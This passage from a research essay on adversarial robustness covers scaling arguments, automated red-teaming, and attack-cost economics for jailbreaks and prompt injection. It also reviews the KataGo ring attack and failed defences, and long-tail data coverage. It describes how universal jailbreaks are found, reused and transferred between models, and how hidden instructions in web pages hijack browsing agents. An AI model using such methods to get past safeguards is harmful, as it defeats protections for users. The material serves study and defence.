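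Even if a good smooth fit exists, training may not find it. Vardi and colleagues proved for small networks that gradient descent can end at a fragile network even when a robust one of the same size exists. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, found a further obstacle that adding parameters can't remove. When a bounded space contains enough points, some are very close together, and if noise gives two neighbours different labels, any function that fits both must be steep between them. They prove that for n examples in d dimensions, the Lipschitz constant grows at least as fast as n^(1/d). This is a serious obstacle only when n is extremely large relative to d. For 14 million images and 2,000 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so the result hardly matters for ImageNet.

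Fitting the training data smoothly also doesn't guarantee robustness on new data, and Bubeck and Sellke left the gap between the two as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes some progress on it, and one of its simpler steps shows how results on the training data can make a model look far better than it is. Suppose a model fits noisy labels perfectly, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and faces attacks that move an input by at most 0.1. Its squared error on the training examples under attack is then at most 0.1² = 0.01. If the noise variance σ² is 0.1, its expected squared error on new examples is at least 0.1, or at least ten times that bound, because no model can predict the noise.

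A developer can also avoid the law by stopping training earlier, because it applies only to models that fit their data more closely than the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge this and add that experiments have confirmed that stopping early helps. If so, a robust model need not be enormous. But training a large network and then teaching a small one to imitate it does not avoid the law, because the bound for the small network hardly changes.

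The main problem with applying the law of robustness to Go is that smoothness concerns small changes. A smooth function gives similar answers to similar inputs, but the strategy that beat KataGo led to positions unlike those in ordinary games. A network could be smooth around every position it had trained on and still misjudge these. The law is therefore decent evidence that small networks will be fragile to slight alterations, but weak evidence that larger ones will be free of rare-case failures.

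Branwen, too, combines bigger networks with a different way of training them. He estimates that a language model like GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, might need 100 trillion, and that ordinary training at that size would take more data than plausibly exists. He suggests training an enormous network on a small, varied data set, with very large adjustments at each step. He hopes that these adjustments would push the network out of solutions that rely on memorising and into ones that generalise, and that the resulting network would be immune to adversarial attacks. He rates his confidence in the essay's proposal as "unlikely".

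### Problems that yielded to computation

Another argument for scale is less mathematical and draws on the field's history. Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, observes that some problems resisted more than a decade of research and were then solved more or less by adding computing power and data. A researcher who had extrapolated from the failed attempts would have wrongly expected those problems to remain unsolved. Adversarial robustness might be another such problem, and thousands of clever defences may have failed because the networks were too small for any defence to work.

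But Gleave also points out that researchers have, by his count, written about 10,000 papers on adversarial examples and still don't know how to solve the problem. This is weaker evidence against scale if the defences failed because the networks were too small. Branwen notes that hardly any other problem from the deep learning of 2013 and 2014 is still around, and he takes this as a sign that robustness needs much more scale than the others did. But networks grew enormously over that decade, so one could equally conclude that robustness is a different kind of problem. The failure of defences for small networks leaves open the possibility that large networks will succeed, though it isn't evidence that they will.

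The analogy is weakest at the training objective. Where scale worked, lower average loss usually meant more of what people wanted, such as more accurate translations or better predictions of the next word. Rare failures barely affect that average, so lowering it further won't necessarily remove them.

Gleave also doubts that all attacks will respond in the same way, which would mean there is no single trend with scale to measure. He guesses that enough adversarial training could eliminate the crude ones, which a model with the right internal representation ought to withstand. But attacks that resemble social engineering (manipulating people) may get worse as models become more capable, because they pick up more of the accidental associations in their data.

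### Searching for failures automatically

On the second view, the failures come from what developers train on. The average loss gives rare cases little weight, and human testers find too few of them. But a program can search for failures continuously, and developers can train on what it finds, using an objective that gives weight to the worst case instead of the average.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) states this view confidently. OpenAI argues that people cannot do red-teaming, the industry's name for adversarial probing by a developer or its contractors, at the necessary scale, because each exercise takes a lot of time and yields too few attacks, with too little variety, to train on. It instead trains a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models while they train to resist. As the defenders improve, the attacker stops being rewarded for its old attacks and has to find new ones. OpenAI calls this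 a "flywheel" in which current models make later ones more robust, and reports a sixth as many failures on its hardest test of one type of attack as four months earlier.

A search program might find a region of inputs that nobody has imagined. This directly answers the strongest part of the case for a fundamental limitation, which is that nobody can give more weight to a region that hasn't been found. Software engineering offers some support. Branwen points out that human reviewers tend to overlook the same bugs, while programs that feed software strange inputs regularly find faults in code that people have used and checked for decades. A program also discovered the strategy that beat KataGo.

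The same precedent also gives reason for doubt, because people still find new bugs. Suppose a system has 1,000 separate weaknesses and a search finds and removes 99% of them. Ten remain, and an attacker needs only one. Training on the 990 would have to remove the other ten as well, which is possible if they share a cause with the 990 but unlikely otherwise. OpenAI reports that stronger versions of its attacker kept finding new threats that could break its existing models.

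An automated search also needs a rule for recognising failure. In OpenAI's set-up, each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack. Winning a game of Go or sending a private file to a stranger is easy to check, but a subtly wrong medical answer is harder, and the search may reward attacks that fool the checker or miss failures the checker doesn't cover. Developers therefore don't have to think of each failure themselves, but they still have to decide which kinds of failure matter.

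Changing the objective raises a similar difficulty. The adversarial objective of Mądry and colleagues covers only the input changes that the developer lists, and there is usually no rule that gives the right answer for other changes. Supporters of new methods can reply that the objective only has to be much better than average loss, not perfect. That seems fair, and the remaining question is an empirical one about how far the improvement carries over to failures outside the search.

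### Making failures expensive

The third view accepts that some gaps will remain and aims to make them harder to exploit. Security engineers have long judged locks and ciphers by the effort needed to break them, which they call the work factor. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose the same standard for language models. They imagine one model that writes a defamatory article on the first attempt and another that resists nine attempts and gives in on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts scores both as complete failures, although the second takes ten times as much work to break.

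The economic argument is simple. An attacker acts only if a success is worth more than it costs. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on testing models over long conversations, defines the expected cost of a success as

$$\hat{c}=\frac{\bar{b}}{\mathrm{ASR}}$$

where b̄ is the average amount spent per attempt and ASR is the attack success rate. If an attempt costs $2 and 1% succeed, each success costs $200, and an attacker who would gain $150 from it has no reason to try. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% raises the cost to $2,000, and so does making each attempt ten times as expensive. For this reason Ehghaghi and colleagues consider expensive attacks a possible substitute for rare successes, and they say that a defender should aim for a cost high enough to deter realistic attackers instead of perfect robustness.

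Vassilev (2026) has a similar aim but starts from a much more pessimistic position. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* presents a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every harmful prompt. Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, told NIST (2026) that the goal is a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, his programme combines a constant search for weaknesses, constant updates, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack gets through.

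OpenAI takes a similar position on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a model reads while working for someone else. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's effort to find and patch attacks on its web-browsing agent before criminals use them. ITPro reported that the company told users the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that it aims to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation". Seven months later, OpenAI was much more optimistic about its automated attacker, but it never claimed that no failures would remain.

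Vassilev and Ehghaghi and colleagues set different thresholds for how expensive an attack must be to prevent it. One is the limit of the attacker's resources, and the other is the value of a successful attack. A thief who can afford an attack will still be deterred if it costs more than it would earn. But a government or a terrorist group may pay far more for a success than anyone could earn from it, so only the limit on their resources matters. The threshold also changes with model size. Gleave remarks that bigger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit, and thinks the two effects roughly cancel out.

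The most serious reply to the cost argument is that an attacker who has paid to find a failure can reuse it. If finding it costs F and each use costs r, the average cost over k uses is F/k + r. An exploit that takes $10,000 to find and 10 cents to use costs $10.10 per success over 1,000 uses. If the finder publishes it, everyone else pays 10 cents per use. *TRACE*'s formula leaves out later reuse, because it divides the spending on a set of attempts by the successes in that set. In Go, an extreme example, Wang and colleagues had to train a program to find the winning strategy, but Gleave and colleagues explain that the result was simple enough for a person to understand.

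For language models, the relevant case is the universal jailbreak, one method that makes a model comply with most harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that a real attacker may need only one, so the cost of finding the first matters more than the average cost. Suppose testers spend $100,000 and find 100 jailbreaks, an average of $1,000 each. If the jailbreaks are unrelated, the first probably cost about $1,000 to find. If they are all variants of a single trick, the testers may have spent most of the $100,000 finding the first one.

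An attack found on one model can also work on another. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a model whose weights they could read and tried them on a different one, which takes less work than attacking the second from scratch. Only 15% of the harmful requests in their test got through this way, so transfer reduces the work of finding attacks but doesn't eliminate it.

Defenders of the cost view have a decent answer to the objection that attackers can reuse an exploit, which is that each use gives the developer a chance to notice it. If the developer blocks the $10,000 exploit after ten uses, each success has cost the attacker about $1,000. The price of an attack therefore depends on how quickly the developer detects and repairs exploits, as well as on the model. This answer works for a chatbot on the developer's own servers. But when anyone can download the model's weights, nobody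 can recall the copies, and when a single success does the harm, a later repair comes too late, so in both cases the only barrier is the cost of finding the exploit in the first place.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to a handful of questions that experiments and proofs can at least partly answer.

Hopes for automated search depend mainly on whether training on known failures generalises, because developers can only train on failures that the search has found. If each repair covers only close variants, the search never ends, and at best it makes the remaining failures harder to find. Those who think the limitation is fundamental expect repairs to be this narrow. Go is a good test case because the developers of KataGo knew exactly which weakness they wanted to remove.

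Ten times as much training data will include kinds of input that are ten times rarer, but a long tail has still rarer kinds that the data will miss. A model that has seen enough odd cases may eventually handle new ones by analogy, as people seem to do, or it may only handle more of the kinds it has already seen.

It also matters whether different models fail on the same attacks. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 0.01% get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Branwen expects models to share weaknesses because they are all too small in the same way. The more weaknesses they share, the less a developer gains from combining them, and the more models an attacker can exploit with one discovery.

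The law of robustness gives a reason to ask whether robustness grows with scale, but it cannot settle the question. Improvement with size would not be enough by itself. It would also have to outpace attackers, who get more computing power and better models too, and apply to strange inputs as well as slightly altered ones.

It is still unclear whether any learner could do better. If every possible learner must have such gaps, only cost is left to debate. Vassilev's proof suggests this is true of safeguards on language models, but other mathematics suggests that better learners may be possible. An announcement from the University of Iowa (2026) describes an analysis in which a neural network's worst-case robustness can be much poorer than that of an ideal classifier for the same task. That shortfall comes from the network rather than the task, so a better learner could in principle remove it.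 People are the obvious candidates for better learners, though they have blind spots too.

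## Go programs: three attempts to remove a known weakness

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against the attack that beat KataGo: adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training games, repeating rounds of attack and repair, and using a different kind of network. All three defended programs won most or all of their games against the original attacking program but lost heavily to new attackers trained against them.

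### Why Go is a favourable test

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, and everyone can see whether the attack worked. The programs are also very strong. Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman at 64 or more visits per move, where a visit is one position the program examines before choosing its move.

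They give other reasons for optimism. Resisting an opponent is part of playing Go well, so the two goals have no basic conflict, whereas an image classifier may have to lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures to resist altered ones. KataGo learns by playing against itself, so in every training game it faces an opponent that is trying to win. Wang and colleagues note that an idealised form of such self-play provably arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. People can also easily teach novices to avoid this weakness.

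If training fails under these conditions, that is a bad sign for harder domains. But Go could be a special case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and nobody designed KataGo to be robust.

### The ring attack

Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by occupying the last of them. When two groups surround each other, the one with fewer liberties is usually captured first, so players constantly count liberties.

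The attacking program (the adversary) builds a small group in an area controlled by the program under attack (the victim). The victim surrounds this group with stones that link up into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties one by one. The victim has many chances to save the ring, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring, which decides the game. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

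Wang and colleagues found this strategy by changing the self-play procedure. Their program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random parameters and first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then later versions, then versions with more search.

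A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first weakness the researchers found was that an adversary could get KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of its games this way when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took only 20 GPU days (a GPU day here is one day of computing on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they trained a new adversary against the patched program, it learned the ring attack.

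The ring adversary took 2,223 GPU days to train, about 14% of KataGo's total. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far above human level. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million, where a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Those last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could be from about 58% to 84%.

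### Other programs and human players

The ring adversary, which loses to weak amateurs, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It did so without further training, even though its search still assumed that it was playing KataGo. One of the researchers commented under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), an essay explaining the attack, that a human who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the best 250.

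David Wu, KataGo's creator, reported in the same discussion that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo misjudged ring positions as badly as KataGo did when he tested them. The win rates were therefore probably low because the adversary had adapted so closely to KataGo, not because the other programs evaluated rings better.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, without computer help during play. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

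### Why a network might miscount rings

Wu thinks the cause may be how KataGo's network counted liberties. The network was convolutional at the time, so each layer combined information from a point and its immediate neighbours, and information crossed the board one step per layer. A natural way for such a network to count liberties is to pass running totals along a group. For example, if the total from the east is three and the next stone has one liberty of its own, the network passes a total of four to the west.

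This works for any group that branches without closing into a loop. In a ring, the network can pass the total all the way round and count the same liberties again. Suppose a ring has five liberties and is fighting a group with seven. The ring will die first unless its owner acts, but if the total goes round twice, the network counts ten liberties and the ring seems safe.

The network could avoid the error by tracking which points it had already counted, but that takes more of its capacity. Wu estimates that large rings in danger of capture occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. The simpler method therefore gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of games, so training does little to replace it. If he is right, the ring attack is a clear example of underspecification and of how little rare cases affect training.

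Some evidence supports this. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but left a surrounded group inside it, KataGo judged them correctly. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The activity differed strongly in a few channels of one layer, and later training on ring positions changed the same channels. This ties the error to rings but doesn't establish that the network counts the way Wu describes. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation that a convolutional network had too little data on rings.

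The hypothesis suggests two remedies: adding more rings to the training games, or using a network that does not depend on passing information between neighbours.

### Adding ring positions to the training games

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was already under way. They added more positions as players online found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. They kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games.

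By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

Tseng and colleagues tested the strongest network from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of this training. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website, a newly adapted ring adversary won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. KataGo's developers added positions from that attack to the training games in February 2024. The researchers adapted their adversary again, and it won 56% of games against a May 2024 network at 65,536 visits by inducing larger, more oblong rings.

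The 27% and 56% figures come from two different adversaries, so the rise doesn't show that the extra training made KataGo worse. But it also doesn't suggest that the researchers were running out of rings to exploit.

The researchers also found a weakness that involves no rings. To encourage a different strategy, they started one adversary from an early version that had not yet learned the ring attack. It learned to beat its victim, the December 2023 network, in 91% of games at 512 visits, using 6% as much computation as the victim's training. It wins by getting the victim to give away two stones for no benefit. The victim could normally capture one stone back, but Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. The adversary arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture, which saves a group of the adversary's stones that should have died.

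In a comment on *Beyond the board*, the researchers' announcement of these results, Wu wrote that the network's predictions for these positions did not change when he changed the version of the repetition rule. His best guess is that the network has learned to ignore the rule because it rarely matters and because similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games. The mistake lies only two or three moves ahead, so extra search fixes it more easily than it fixes the misjudged rings. Pelrine reproduced the attack when KataGo used a single visit, but failed at 256 and 512 visits.

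He could carry out the new ring attacks himself. He failed more than 20 times before reproducing the attack designed for the December 2023 network, which was playing at 512 visits. With the later, larger-ring attack, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits after two failures. Training had made the attack harder for a person to carry out, but much of that protection disappeared once the program found an easier variant.

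Adding training positions seems to work better for narrower weaknesses. Go programs used to struggle with the "flying dagger", a complicated opening sequence in one corner of the board, and KataGo was trained on hand-made positions to fix this. The researcher who commented on the win rates also wrote that, because of such countermeasures, nobody can now consistently beat top programs with the sequence. But a single opening has far fewer variants than a ring, and the researcher doesn't mention any adversary trained to look for them.

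### Nine rounds of attack and repair

KataGo's developers had added a few kinds of ring to its training data by hand. Tseng and colleagues tested whether training a program against new attacks until none were left would make it robust. They started with the undefended KataGo and the original ring adversary, and trained the two in turn. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, which preserved its general skill. When its win rate stopped improving, they froze KataGo and trained the adversary against it. They repeated this for nine rounds.

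In each round, the victim at 256 visits soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training with, but rarely all of them, even though the adversary otherwise played poorly. It also continued to beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. One commenter on the 2023 essay had imagined a program that learned to avoid rings in one corner of the board, forgot this while learning about the next corner, and repeated the cycle endlessly. The victim avoided this kind of forgetting because its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds, but it did not recognise the danger in new rings.

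The ninth adversary, trained against the final victim, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. Training it took 26% as much computation as training the victim. All nine adversaries exploited rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. For people, these differences are subtle and barely change how hard the attack is to defend against.

The ninth adversary had learned by playing every earlier version of the victim, an advantage an outside attacker would lack, so the researchers trained another adversary that had never met those versions. It used less than 5% of the victim's computation and won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and it had stopped improving after 1,401 GPU days. *Iterated adversarial training*, the team's page on this defence, reports a similar result for an adversary that began from the original ring attack. That adversary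 won 91.5% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

This is the most encouraging result for adversarial training in these experiments. The original adversary had won 97.3% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, so nine rounds of training combined with more search clearly helped. But an adversary that stops improving may have settled on a poor strategy. The researchers think this happened to several adversaries in the nine rounds, whose victims looked unusually robust until the ninth adversary beat them too.

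### A transformer network

A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, can combine information from distant points within a single layer. If the ring weakness came from passing totals between neighbours, a transformer might avoid it. In 2023 Wu wrote that he had "genuinely no idea" whether it would.

Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU days. It was weaker than KataGo with the same computation per move, but they estimate that at 32,768 visits it plays at the level of the best humans. Their page on the program, *Vision transformer*, reports that it won two of three games against Go professionals. The loss came from the flying dagger opening, for which it had no special training.

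The original ring adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring attack at 65,536 visits. Branwen had speculated that convolutional networks might be inherently vulnerable, but wrote under *Beyond the board* that he had apparently been wrong.

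The experiment is good evidence that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness. It is weaker evidence about what a better transformer would do, because this one had only about 4% as much training as the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues first attacked. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem.

The type of network may still matter somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), by Ju, Wu and colleagues, compared a convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, both trained on a million games between strong human players. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the mixed network reduced what the paper calls the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. The games came from an adversary that had trained against KataGo, so the result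 concerns an existing attack. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against that adversary but lost once the adversary could adapt.

### Too many kinds of ring

Tseng and colleagues blame defences that generalise too little from each example and training that contains too little variety. In self-play, the program's only opponent is equally strong and assesses positions the same way. If each side rates large rings as safe, neither is likely to attack one, and the error can persist through millions of games.

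In a comment on *Beyond the board*, Wu explains why adding examples is slow. He lists ten factors that affect how a fight over a ring should go, such as the ring's size, whether the group inside it is alive, and how many liberties each group has. Even if each factor had only two possible values, there would be 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and several factors have more. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them, and too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings. An adversary needs only one combination that the victim handles badly, and has little reason to look for others after finding it. Each round of training may therefore reveal one or two of a great many gaps.

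The researchers see two ways forward. One is to train the victim against a large collection of attacks, which might eventually protect it because it needs little computation to learn to resist any fixed attack. Finding the attacks takes much more, and the attacking side of the nine-round experiment used 18 times as much computation as the defending side. Faster attack methods would help, as would training against a varied group of opponents. The other is a learning method that learns more from each example, so that a program that has seen a few kinds of ring can handle rings in general, as an amateur can.

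### How far the gap is closed

Training eliminated, or nearly eliminated, losses to known attacks. The original adversary no longer beats KataGo, and the victim in the nine-round experiment lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained on.

None of the three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested closed the gap for the whole class of attacks. The class is easy to define, since every attack in it involves capturing a ring of stones. Yet variants of the attack still won a large share of games after both forms of adversarial training, and the transformer did no better.

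Whether the defences stop an attacker depends on how much the attacker trains and how much the victim searches. At 512 visits, the nine-round defence made little difference to an attacker with modest training compute. At 4,096 visits, the two adversaries without access to earlier victims almost always lost. Someone defending a Go server might reasonably accept that. But the ninth adversary's success at 65,536 visits shows that a better-trained attacker can get through, and nobody has established how little training this takes.

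Supporters of scale can also reply that these networks are too small, perhaps by a factor of a thousand if Branwen's rough estimate is right. The experiments do not test this, because none of the defences used a network near that size. But the experiments are evidence against the more optimistic view that a program far above human level will need only a little extra training to correct a mistake that amateurs can see.

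### KataGo's networks in 2026

KataGo has since adopted transformers itself. AI Sensei, which sells computer analysis of Go games, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new design works very well for Go. It has moved its servers to the strongest of these networks and says that they misread complicated fights less often. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, which is about ordinary games, and it doesn't mention rings.

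There appears to be no published test of the ring attack on the new networks. The results for the earlier transformer give some reason to expect that the weakness remains, but that program was weaker and was trained only on self-play games. If KataGo's developers still include ring positions in training, the new networks combine two defences that Tseng and colleagues tested only separately. Replaying the old attacks would not show whether the weakness is gone, because earlier KataGo networks withstood those attacks and then lost to retrained adversaries. Someone would have to train an adversary against the new networks. Wang and colleagues used 1,155 GPU days to train theirs against an earlier KataGo network in 2023.

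## Does wider training data cover the rare cases?

KataGo's self-play games contained very few large rings of stones in danger of capture, so its developers had to write such positions by hand. An alternative is to gather enough varied data that few kinds of case are missing. This works to some extent, because a larger sample includes rarer kinds of input. But when there are many rare kinds, the unseen portion shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Models also often learn poorly from examples they have seen only once or twice, and an opponent can choose cases that ordinary data would never contain.

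### How much of the tail remains unseen

Suppose a fleet of cars records a million traffic scenes, and the developer sorts them into types. It might seem impossible to know how often the cars will meet a type that is missing from the records. But Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate this during their wartime work on German ciphers. The probability that the next case belongs to an unseen type is about

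$$\frac{N_1}{n}$$

where n is the size of the sample and N₁ is the number of types that appear in it exactly once. If 2,000 types of scene appear once, the estimate is 2,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.2%. Over the next 100 million scenes, the fleet should expect about 200,000 that belong to types missing from the original records.

A type with frequency θ appears exactly once in n draws with probability nθ(1 − θ)^(n−1). Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives the sum of θ(1 − θ)^(n−1), which is the probability that the nth draw is of a new type. The estimate assumes that future cases come from the same distribution, so it fails if the fleet moves to a snowier city. It also depends on how finely the developer sorts the scenes, since finer sorting produces more types that appear once.

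The share of future cases whose type never appears in the training data can be large. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers 50,000 types in which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, a pattern close to that of words in ordinary text. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only example of their type, so about 17% of future cases will belong to types the learner has never seen. By direct calculation from these frequencies, those cases are spread across roughly 37,000 missing types, each very rare.

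### The slow return on more data

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) calculates how fast the unseen share, the proportion of cases whose type the learner hasn't seen, falls as the sample grows. If the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i², then after n examples the learner has probably seen the types with a frequency above about 1/n, which are roughly the √n most common. The frequencies of the remaining types add up to about 1/√n, so cutting the unseen share to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data. The unseen share is about 1% after 10,000 examples and 0.1% after a million.

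For a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), the unseen share falls in proportion to

$$n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$$

Extra data reduces error much more slowly when the tail is heavier. At α = 0.1 the exponent is −1/11, so cutting error tenfold takes 100 billion times as much data. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 65,000 concepts occur in a database of scholarly work and found an α of about 0.23. If Hutter's formula applied to a model learning those concepts, cutting its error tenfold would take roughly 220,000 times as much data.

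Rare cases are hard to cover more because of the shape of the tail than because of the number of types. If all m types were equally common, the unseen share after n examples would be about e^(−n/m), and each tenfold cut would take only another 2.3m examples. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) draws the same contrast.

Hutter's learner memorises the right answer for each type it has seen and makes an error on every other type. He calls it "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning. A real network might do better by generalising from one type to another, or worse if it needs more than one example to learn a type.

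A type that appears once among n training examples may have a frequency of around 1/n, in which case memorising it will help with future cases, or it may be so rare that it will hardly ever recur. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two, and Feldman proves that, when the tail is long, a learner has to memorise both sorts to get close to the lowest possible error. In his example with 50,000 types, a learner that fits the single examples poorly has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. Techniques that limit memorisation, such as compressing a model or protecting the privacy of people in the data, therefore tend to reduce accuracy most on rare groups. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments on images and text supported the theory, but that it is unknown how far the theoretical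 results extend to more typical data.

### Rare facts and rare objects

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested how much a language model's knowledge depends on repetition. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The count is crude, since only a third of the documents in a manual check contained enough information to answer the question.

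Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, once on the full data and once without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Removing the documents greatly reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them, but made little difference on questions that had few, because the model did badly on those even with the full data.

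"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" argues that collecting more web text would probably not help much. Facts that were rare in one large collection were usually rare in the others too, so combining collections mostly adds more documents about the same common facts. The paper also extrapolates from BLOOM models of different sizes to estimate that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Its introduction gives 10^15 as an example of the size needed, so the estimate is very rough at best.

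Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern in 34 models that match images with text or generate images from it. They counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in the training data. Each tenfold increase in a concept's training examples was associated with a roughly constant gain in performance. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds 10 points, the next 10 points take 9,000 more examples, and the 10 after that take 90,000 more.

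The pattern also held for models trained only on 30 million synthetic images and captions. Synthetic data therefore doesn't remove the dependence on frequency, but it lets a developer choose the frequencies. The developer can generate thousands of examples of a rare concept. As with giving rare cases more weight in training, this works only for gaps the developer knows about.

Udandarao and colleagues then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts. The image-recognition models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Part of this gap may reflect the difficulty of the concepts, which include species that many people couldn't name, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The gap was also narrowing among the larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

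### What newer models have changed

Models are still less accurate on rarer topics. Smith and colleagues asked 38 language models for scholarly references on 24 topics, which had anywhere from fewer than 50 to millions of publications, and checked about 8,900 of the answers. Across the 16 models in their main analysis, model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports factual accuracy scores for GPT-5 of 0.74 to 0.88 on well-known places and other entities, and 0.50 to 0.63 on obscure ones. The smaller Llama and Qwen models were about half as accurate on obscure entities as on well-known ones.

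The pattern differs between models. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled a smaller share of the known facts about obscure entities than about popular ones (34% against 47%), but more of what it stated about the obscure ones was correct (69% against 62%). A model that writes less about unfamiliar subjects can be more reliable on them, even though it knows less about them.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge to the older explanation in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They distinguish facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but can't retrieve. To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to a fact and asked it to supply the missing piece. To test knowledge, they asked four differently worded questions without the passage, two of which reversed the direction of the fact. For example, a model may know where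 a band first played but fail to name the band when given the place.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts in the test but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer immediately. The most advanced models stored popular and obscure facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but their recall rates for the two often differed by more than 25 points. When the models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

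This contradicts part of the earlier account. The newest models get many rare facts wrong because they fail to recall what they have stored from training, and extra inference-time compute can correct some of these errors without new data. But the definitions make recall look worse than storage, because a model gets credit for storing a fact if it passes either of two tests, and for knowing it only if it passes all four. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers probably train on and other websites copy, so the results are weaker evidence about facts that appear once in an obscure document and no evidence about facts that appear nowhere.

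Retrieval avoids some of the problem by having a program look up documents and give them to the model along with the question. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the right Wikipedia paragraph, accuracy was no longer lower on rare facts. An ordinary search program that picked out three paragraphs also helped, especially on questions about rare facts. But retrieval works only if someone has written the answer down and the search finds it, and a Go program facing an unusual ring of stones has nothing comparable to look up.

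### The floor set by facts seen once

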